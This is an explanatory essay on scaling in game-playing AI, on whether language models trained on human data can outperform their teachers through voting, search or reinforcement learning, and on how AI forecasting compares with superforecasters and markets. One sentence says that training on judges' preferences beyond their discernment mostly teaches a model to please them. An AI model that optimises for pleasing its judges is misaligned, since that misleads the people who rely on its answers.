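Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies strength by 10^α. Because Elo is a logarithm of strength, each tenfold increase adds the same 400α Elo points, and a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute is a straight line.

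The exponent varies considerably between games:

| Game | Exponent for training compute | Elo gain from ten times the compute | Score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | about 510 | 71% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

Jones describes the Hex result as winning about two-thirds of games with twice the compute, and compares it to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player who draws two numbers against one has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. The analogy suggests that an agent's compute gives it a pool of strategies, and that the player with the best strategy wins. But the contest has an exponent of exactly 1, so the measured gain in Hex is larger than the contest predicts, and the gains in the other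 games are much smaller.

### Connect Four and Pentago

In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago they need five in a row, and each turn ends with the player rotating a quarter of the board. Pentago offers up to 288 moves a turn, compared with seven in Connect Four, but its games are shorter.

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents with networks of different sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, repeating each run six times. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. A solver provided perfect play in Connect Four. For Pentago, they used their best agent with ten times as much search, plus a four-terabyte database of solved positions that made its first 17 moves perfect.

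In both games, ratings rose in a straight line with training compute and levelled off only near perfect play. The largest Connect Four networks finished within ten Elo points of the solver, equivalent to scoring at least 48.6% against it. The two games had nearly identical exponents despite large differences in the number of available moves. Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games may share an exponent, though Oware, an African game in which players move seeds between pits, doesn't fit the same class. They also warn that better training settings might change the exponents, so the straight-line relationship is better established than its slope.

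Network size has its own power law. If an agent trains for long enough, its strength is proportional to N^0.88 in Connect Four, where N is the number of adjustable values in the network. Strength also grows as C^0.55 when each agent has the best network size for its budget. Setting the two equal gives

N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.625

so a budget ten times larger calls for a network about four times larger. The sizes of the best agents in the experiments closely followed this prediction.

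The networks achieved near-perfect results in matches but still handled some positions poorly. Neumann and Gros tested fully trained Connect Four networks, without search, on positions from games of random moves. Even the largest networks' move choices were far from the solver's, and their predictions of the winner hardly improved with size. KataGo's blind spot in Go is a similar weakness.

### Why common positions come first

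The frequency of positions may explain both the steady gains and the weakness in unusual positions. In a game with seven possible moves a turn, where different sequences of moves never lead to the same position, players who move at random will reach each of the seven positions after one move in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves in a forty-ninth. A position's frequency is therefore roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank in the list of most common positions. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, also describes the frequency of words.

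In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found much the same pattern in games between trained agents. They also found that agents judged common positions more accurately than rare ones. This is surprising because the most common positions come early in the game, when the most play is left to calculate. A Connect Four solver takes far longer to evaluate these positions than the rarer, later ones.

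These results resemble the predictions of a theory of language models in which a network learns skills in order of how often it needs them. A larger network can learn more skills, but it needs the new ones less often, so they improve its average performance by less. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, the gains from increasing the network's size do too.

To test the connection, Neumann and Gros varied the randomness in trained Connect Four agents' move choices. This changed how quickly a position's frequency fell with its rank, and the exponent linking strength to network size also changed. The effect appeared even over a range where the extra randomness didn't make the agents' choices noticeably worse. This is good evidence that the frequency of positions affects the returns to size, but the theory doesn't yet predict by how much. Its simple form requires frequency to fall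 faster than 1/rank, whereas in the agents' training games it fell at about that rate or slightly more slowly.

In Oware and checkers, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then got worse. In Oware, the decline began well below the ceiling, and agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Players remove pieces during play in both games, so many games end in the same few simple positions. Those positions become common in the training data even though search can handle them easily.

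The largest Oware networks became very accurate in these endings but worse in the opening. During training, their evaluations of early positions improved at first and later got worse. Neumann and Gros think the networks forgot the openings because their estimates of early positions kept changing, while the results of the endings stayed fixed. Their evidence is clearer in Oware than in checkers.

### Whether larger games behave the same way

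Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, the games that show steady returns, are all small enough for AI systems to reach perfect play with little compute. Connect Four has about 10^14 possible positions, checkers about a million times more, and chess between 10^40 and 10^50. A network needs only about 500,000 adjustable values to play 9×9 Hex perfectly.

Jones's results give some reason to expect the pattern to continue. The formula he fitted to the smaller boards predicted results on larger ones, and the predictions became more accurate as he included more board sizes. For a 19×19 board, the size used in Go, the formula gives about 4 × 10^24 operations for perfect Hex. That would take roughly 90,000 years on the same graphics card, or about a year on 100,000 of them. But this estimate extrapolates ten sizes beyond the largest board he tested, and no program can play perfectly at that size for comparison.

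The straight lines for Hex are in Elo, and Hex has no draws to compress the ratings. Games with many draws behave differently. In chess, the Elo gain from each doubling of thinking compute falls steadily. Draws cause much of that decline, but they can't explain all of it. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) note that deeper search also brought falling gains in Othello, where draws are rare. They argue that chess programs of the time seemed to gain steadily from each extra ply only because the programs still made so many mistakes that deeper search could correct.

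Their evidence concerns thinking compute in programs whose evaluation of positions stays the same. It is compatible with the results of Jones and of Neumann and Gros, because they measured training compute, which improves the evaluation itself, and let the network grow with the budget.

The rate of improvement doesn't reliably show how much room is left. On Jones's 9×9 line, doubling compute adds as many points to an agent 1,500 points below perfect play as to one 200 points below it. A slowdown isn't reliable evidence that perfect play is near, either. If the relationship between compute and network size in Connect Four and Pentago also applied to Go, AlphaGo Zero's network would have been up to a hundred times too small for its training. The network's size could then explain its slow improvement late in training, and perfect play could still be far above it.

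## Models trained on human examples: whether the teacher sets the limit

The strongest game programs surpassed people by searching, by playing against themselves, or both. Large language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote. A model trained only by imitation can outperform all its teachers if their mistakes are independent, though the clearest demonstration used weak chess players. A model can improve further by choosing among many attempts, or through extra training on tasks that a computer can grade. Researchers disagree about how much new ability this extra training adds.

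### The imitation argument

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a short proof that a pure imitator can't beat its best teacher. In plain terms, it runs as follows:

1. The model learns to give each answer as often as its teachers do.
2. Each teacher is equally likely to have written about any given question.
3. Users draw answers with exactly the probabilities that the model learned.
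4. The model therefore performs like a teacher picked at random for each question, so its score is the average of the teachers' scores.
5. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so the model can't beat its best teacher.

By this argument, a model trained on three teachers who score 50%, 60% and 70% on a test would score 60%, their average. It would match its best teacher only if all the teachers were equally good.

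The proof is valid, but people write more about some subjects than others. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test split evenly between the subjects. If each of them wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, a perfect imitator would get 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, on both halves of the test. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They also describe how a model could combine facts from different people. If one writer knows where a composer was born and another knows which river runs through that town, the model may be able to name the river in the composer's birthplace, even though neither writer could.

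This helps explain why language models know about more subjects than any individual, but not how a model could beat the best lawyer at law. That requires either choosing answers some way other than sampling from the learned probabilities, or adding training that goes beyond imitation.

### Cancelling independent errors

Suppose several people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

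0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The majority is therefore right 65% of the time. With eleven voters it is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time.

Taking a majority vote doesn't cancel errors that all the voters share. Suppose all the voters hold the same misconception on a fifth of the questions and are right 75% of the time on the rest. Each still scores 60% overall, but the majority can't score above 80%, however many voters there are.

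Lowering a language model's temperature setting can have an effect similar to taking a vote. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and at temperature 1 it picks words with those probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, which is the one its teachers would have chosen most often.

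Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the experts it learns from by training GPT-2, an early language model, on facts about fictional people and places. A hundred simulated experts wrote the text, and each knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. When the model sampled its answers at temperature 1, it was right about as often as a single expert. When it always chose its most likely answer, at temperature 0, it was right more than 80% of the time. This worked because about twenty experts agreed on each correct answer, while the others were spread over many wrong ones. If each question had only two possible answers, most of these experts would have agreed on the wrong one.

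### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in games between people. They started with about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained three models, each on games by players rated no higher than a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game and were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

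Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give about 1450 for the first. The first was therefore rated 450 to 500 points above the best players in its training data, and the second about 200 points above. Neither model exceeded its cap at temperature 1, as the proof predicts, and the model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap at all.

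Most of the improvement came from a few critical positions. Lowering the temperature for the weakest model raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so the most popular move is usually better than the move a typical player makes.

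Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training games were less varied. Players rated 1000 may play like 1500-rated players who make random mistakes, whereas players rated 1500 may all lack the same knowledge that 2000-rated players have. In common positions, moves did vary less in the data with the higher cap. But this doesn't show that the stronger players share their remaining mistakes, because they may just agree more often on good moves. The models' small size may also have mattered, since both successful ones stopped at about the same level.

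The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can pass the best human, because 1500 is an ordinary amateur's rating. Zhang and colleagues claim only that errors cancel, and they offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts this way.

### A chess engine as the teacher

Replacing the human teacher with a chess engine raises the limit considerably. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained neural networks on the resulting 15 billion estimates. To choose a move, a network estimates the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest value, without searching ahead.

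The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It was still much weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, a gap at which Stockfish would be expected to score about 91% of the points in games between them. The network's two ratings aren't directly comparable because they come from different pools of opponents.

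A better teacher probably wouldn't have closed the gap. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to judge each move, a smaller network trained on those judgments solved about the same share of chess puzzles. Larger networks did play better, with ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299 for 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. The network's size and lack of search therefore seem to have limited it more than the quality of Stockfish's judgments did.

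With the same number of examples, networks trained on Stockfish's estimates for individual moves were about 250 points stronger than networks trained only on which move it preferred. Records of human games contain only the players' choices, with no reliable estimate of how good the alternatives were.

### Thinking longer and choosing the best attempt

Another way past the teacher is to use more thinking compute. The tournament shows how much search adds to networks that have already finished training:

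| Program | Rating choosing moves without search | Rating with 400 simulations a move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |

Language models can make repeated attempts at a problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But the correct answer would appear only two or three times, so a majority vote would probably choose a common mistake. A proof checker or a set of program tests could pick out the correct attempt.

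This method takes much more computation as problems get harder. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Developers then have reason to change the model so that it succeeds more often.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results. On checkable tasks, a program can give the reward, for instance by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on code. What people would have written no longer directly limits the model, because an unfamiliar method earns the full reward if it works.

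A common version, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times. Each attempt gets a mark of 1 or 0, and the training signal is

(mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each successful attempt gets a signal of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

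*Compete Then Collaborate*, a small 2026 study, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same programming exercises. A student model solved 5.9% of competition problems before training and 2.9% after imitating solutions from several stronger models. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 7.4%, with a peak of 8.8%. These percentages would fit a test of 68 problems, which would make the improvement over the untrained model one or two problems. The harm from imitation is better supported, because it also appeared on easier problems with students of two sizes.

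### Does this training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability more reliable. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its reinforcement-learning version at 128 attempts.

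In a separate training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Training probably concentrates on the methods that succeed most often and loses rarer ones that some problems need. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model could widen the range of problems a student model solved, which did not happen in *Compete Then Collaborate*. The difference may come from the kind of example used, since Yue and colleagues' student learned from long written reasoning.

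The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model can reach correct answers by lucky guessing. Every answer in AIME, a mathematics competition they used, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer on 64% of problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

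Guessing probably doesn't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. But Wen and colleagues cite other work in which a trained model kept its lead in programming even with many attempts.

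*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and suggests that models learn to solve some while losing the ability to solve others. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the gain did not show in the total. Luck could account for some of these changes, because a problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in any one test of 256 attempts. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts provides stronger evidence of a gain, since it raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

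The losses also seem partly avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a training method that preserves the ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from this, though the tests covered only one family of models. In programming, *SWE-growth* (2026) reports a student that solved 20 of 688 tasks that neither its teacher nor its earlier version had solved. On a slightly larger set, the student gained 65 tasks and lost 44. The net gain of 21 is the safer figure, because even an unchanged model would probably solve a different set of tasks on a second try.

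Other researchers argue that training only sharpens existing ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model as it trained on school mathematics. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems it could solve before training, but the rise in pass@256 is slight evidence against it. Their better evidence comes from the model's internals, which distinguished sound reasoning from planted mistakes no better after training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that emerged only during training. Neither result shows whether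 the model can solve a kind of problem it could not solve before.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the solution in about 0.5% of attempts. Raising the accuracy of each step to 98% increases this to 36%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this is how reinforcement learning enables models to complete long solutions.

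Models can also learn to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) describes a model that learned to combine numbers to reach a target, then solved larger puzzles and used arrangements of operations it had not met in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that success on unfamiliar combinations of programming skills rose from near zero to 60–70%. But in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), reinforcement learning had no effect on a combined task when the model's earlier training had included only the separate skills. It did help when that training had included even a few combined examples. General language models have seen many combinations of skills in human text, so reinforcement learning can probably help them combine skills.

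Inventing a new strategy is harder. *RL Grokking Recipe* found that models almost never succeeded on simulations with a new kind of motion, and *OMEGA* (2025) found the same for most mathematics problems that needed a new approach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. This fits most of the evidence and follows from how the training works, since a model has nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. AlphaGo Zero could start without human games because it played an opponent of its own strength, so it always had some wins to learn from.

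Reinforcement learning could take models past human level even if it only makes their existing abilities more reliable. A base model might occasionally produce a solution that no person would have found, and training could make such solutions common. Models have already proved mathematical results that no person had proved. Most published experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters because of cost, as Wen and colleagues note, so they may understate what larger models gain from longer training.

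### Which tasks should let models pass the best human

General models should surpass the best humans most clearly on tasks where a program can check answers using little compute and the model already succeeds occasionally. Examples are mathematics with checkable proofs, competitive programming and making programs run faster. Developers can use the same check to train the model and to choose among its attempts. Progress should be slower on problems that need an idea the model almost never produces, unless developers can supply easier problems that lead up to it.

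Models should beat individuals at tasks that draw on many people's knowledge, such as answering questions across several professions. When people make independent errors, a model trained on their answers should do about as well as a good vote among them. It should stay closer to human level where experts share misconceptions and the right answer is hard to check.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with automatic marking as "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks". Work in literary criticism or long-term political strategy cannot be marked this way. Human judges can still help, because people can often recognise an answer that is better than any they could produce. But once the judges can no longer tell which of two answers is better, further training on their choices will mostly teach the model to please them.

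Forecasting and persuasion fall in between. Outcomes show whether a forecast was good, but they take time and involve luck. Averaging out individual forecasters' errors should therefore bring models level with a good group of forecasters before any further training takes them beyond it. In persuasion, developers can measure whether people change their minds, but each measurement requires a person, which costs far more than running a proof checker.

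## Forecasting world events

AI systems now forecast elections, wars and economic figures about as accurately as the best human forecasters. How much further they can go depends on how much of the remaining error comes from poor judgement rather than from events nobody could have foreseen, which nobody has measured. Some forecasters expect almost no room for improvement over the best humans. Others expect enough for an AI system to differ from a market price of 50% by more than 20 percentage points and usually be right about the direction.

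The human benchmark is usually a prediction market or a group of superforecasters, people who have repeatedly beaten other forecasters in tournaments. On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance.

### The Brier score and irreducible uncertainty

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores

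(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Even an ideal forecaster can't score zero, because of irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict from the information available. If p is the best estimate that anyone could make from that information, and a forecaster says q, then

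expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the best possible estimate is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01. Distinguishing that difference clearly from luck would take more than 300 such questions.

Nobody can observe p, because we see only one outcome for each event. A forecaster who averages 0.11 on a set of questions may therefore be as good as possible on them or may have a lot of room to improve.

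### Bots against professional forecasters

Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has compared teams of its professional forecasters with teams of the best bots. A bot is usually a general language model with extra software that searches the news, makes several forecasts and combines them. The bots can't see the professionals' answers, and both sides forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

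Metaculus scores these contests with logarithms instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 18% less probability, for example 49% instead of 60%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
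| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The first four results come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research. The last comes from Metaculus's spring analysis, which covers 99 questions. The professionals' lead in spring 2026 was small enough to be due to chance, though the range also allows for a real lead of almost five points.

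Nine of the ten professionals finished with a higher total score than any individual bot. Against the professional team, the best bot alone scored −4.5 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse, because they included weaker bots. Combining a few good bots probably cancels some of their errors, but Metaculus warns that the differences between small teams are mostly noise.

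Bots and people also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Forecasters on the site then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

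Winning one cup of about fifty questions is weak evidence of superior skill. One of Preseen's bots fell from the top ten in spring to about 40th partway through the summer. The human entrants may not be the world's best, and the cup tests forecasts over only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

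### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses many more questions. Some are about data series such as share prices and economic statistics, while others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

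The comparison with humans is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Another problem is that systems can do well on the market questions by copying the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared entrants with the prices they had received. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten the price once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.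 Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

The gap on market questions had been much larger a few months earlier. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives spring Brier scores of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI.

AI's performance also depends on the type of question. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens first, for example how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins an election. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, though they had no recent measurements.

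### Evidence of room above the market

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and make forecasts independently. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them. A final statistical step moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to make forecasts that are too close to it. A model may forecast 60% when the evidence supports 85%, which worsens its expected Brier score by (0.85 − 0.6)², or about 0.06.

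| Forecaster | Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions | Brier score on actively traded markets |
|---|---|---|
| Median of a public survey | 0.145 | not tested |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Median of superforecasters | 0.111 | not tested |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| Market price | not tested | 0.111 |

On ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster's small lead over the superforecasters could be luck. In a test of 1,610 forecasts on 322 separate questions from actively traded markets, it was less accurate than the market price. But combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone.

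This suggests that forecasts can be somewhat more accurate than market prices. If a price were the best estimate from the available information, mixing in another forecast could only make it worse on average. The AIA Forecaster must have picked up something that traders had missed or underweighted.

That conclusion depends on the system not having seen the answers. Alur and colleagues tested it on events that had already happened, and estimate that about 1.65% of its search results revealed something from after the forecast date. Their checks were designed to exaggerate the effect of these leaks. *AI forecasting in 2026* still questions claims of parity based on past events. It also describes a live test of the AIA Forecaster on 64 markets, where the system's Brier score was about 0.100. The test was too small to show whether the system was more or less accurate than the market.

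### What further accuracy costs

The resources needed for better forecasts are harder to estimate than those needed for better chess, because forecasting bots differ in their models, search tools and design at once. In the bot tournament of autumn 2025, the five best bots with added forecasting software beat simpler bots by 5 to 11 points a question. *AI forecasting in 2026* equates this lead with about nine months of progress in the underlying models, which had been gaining 0.9 points a month.

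Prize-winning bot makers also used more thinking compute, typically making about 28 language model calls per question, compared with seven for the others. Some of those calls were used to do research and criticize earlier forecasts, so the figures don't measure the gain from simply repeating a forecast four times as often.

Finding more information also helps, since more computation can't replace news that the system has never seen. In one of Alur and colleagues' experiments, letting the system choose its own searches lowered its Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.123 to 0.114. For live markets, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search made the score 3.6 times worse.

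AI forecasts are already far cheaper than human ones. Hindustan Times reports that a prediction from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while an AI forecast from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At these prices, many more people could afford forecasts as good as the best human ones, even if accuracy stopped improving.

Startup founders also cite their trading profits as evidence of accuracy. Theo Summer, co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. FutureSearch claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%. Successful traders are much more likely to publicise their results than unsuccessful ones, so a few impressive returns don't show how well AI traders do in general.

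Even real profits wouldn't show that AI is more accurate than the best humans. Astral Codex Ten points out that a bot can check hundreds of small markets for mistakes each week, while a person may need several hours to investigate one. The founder behind the $35 claim said he couldn't repeat his return because his AI had already made the easy profits.

### The case for a low ceiling

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few real-world tasks in which AI can surpass people as decisively as it has in chess. They expect many other tasks to have high irreducible error, and they think human performance is already "essentially near that limit". Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections,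 especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

The results so far don't refute them. A bot won the Metaculus Cup, but it was competing against individuals, and the professional team was still slightly ahead of the bot team in spring 2026. The prediction may become harder to test as human forecasters use AI for more of their research.

The best-known evidence for a low ceiling is older. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting markets with polls and simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. Their football model started from the 58% of games that home teams win and adjusted for the two teams' recent records:

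chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

If the home team had won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 50%, the model would give the home team a 70.5% chance of winning.

Goel and colleagues compared predictions of the points difference in football games using root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. It was 14.5 points for a model that used only home advantage, 13.7 for a model that also used teams' records, and 13.3 for the betting markets. The markets were therefore only 3% better than the second model, which was still very simple, and 1% better than a poll of football enthusiasts. For films' opening revenue, the markets' advantage was about 6%.

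Two methods can perform similarly because both are near the best possible accuracy or because both have missed the same information. Goel and colleagues checked for missed information by adding the teams' identities and other details to the market's prediction, but the error didn't fall. The market therefore probably didn't miss anything simple, although a much better analyst might still have found something in injuries or tactics.

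Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, applied its lesson to AI in July 2026. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he predicts that AI will become at most slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next couple of years. He thinks most events people care about are as chaotic as next month's weather, and that simple rules already capture most of what anyone can predict. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he regards forecasting as an exception and expects AI eventually to become "wildly superhuman at most things".

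### The limit on weather forecasts

Weather is a useful comparison because researchers can estimate a limit from the physics of the atmosphere. Small errors in the measured starting conditions grow until a forecast is no better than knowing the usual weather for the time of year. The classic estimate, dating to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in the 1960s, is that this takes about two weeks, and Hindustan Times gives 15 days.

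Researchers have since tested this limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model. They adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed, and the adjusted forecasts remained useful well beyond two weeks. Nobody could make those adjustments in advance, and some of them probably compensated for faults in the model. Still, the experiment suggests that imperfect knowledge of the starting conditions causes part of the practical limit.

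There are no comparable equations for elections or wars, but how far ahead people can usefully forecast them has also turned out to depend on skill. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. An estimate of the human limit based only on ordinary forecasters would therefore have been much too low.

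### Alexander's reply

Alexander's main objection to the 2010 study is that sport is a poor guide to other events. Leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, because a predictable game would be dull. A small improvement over a simple model may therefore be a large share of what anyone could hope to gain. In football, the markets' advantage over the model based on teams' records was half as large as the gain from adding those records in the first place. (Alexander gives these gains as percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

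Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of the total. The error was 13.0 points for the betting exchange TradeSports, 13.2 for the Las Vegas market and 13.5 for the simple model, so the markets' advantage was still small. This weakens the objection, though even those games were played under rules meant to keep teams evenly matched.

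Alexander also compares how much uncertainty people remove in each field. In sport, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than answering 50% to every question. Metaculus's professionals, who mostly face geopolitical questions, beat that baseline by 0.13. So the professionals have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports data would suggest there is to remove.

This shows that the sports figure isn't a ceiling for geopolitics, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much room remains. Suppose half the questions in a tournament are true coin flips and the other half are 99% certain to anyone with common sense. Nobody can improve on 0.25 on the coin flips, and everybody scores about 0.01 on the near-certainties, an improvement of 0.24. The average improvement is then 0.12, which is close to the professionals' 0.13 but leaves no room for a better forecaster.

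Skill improves forecasts on real questions. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.034 better than the public's, a gap nearly as large as the whole improvement in sport. But most of the superforecasters' remaining score of about 0.12 could still be irreducible error.

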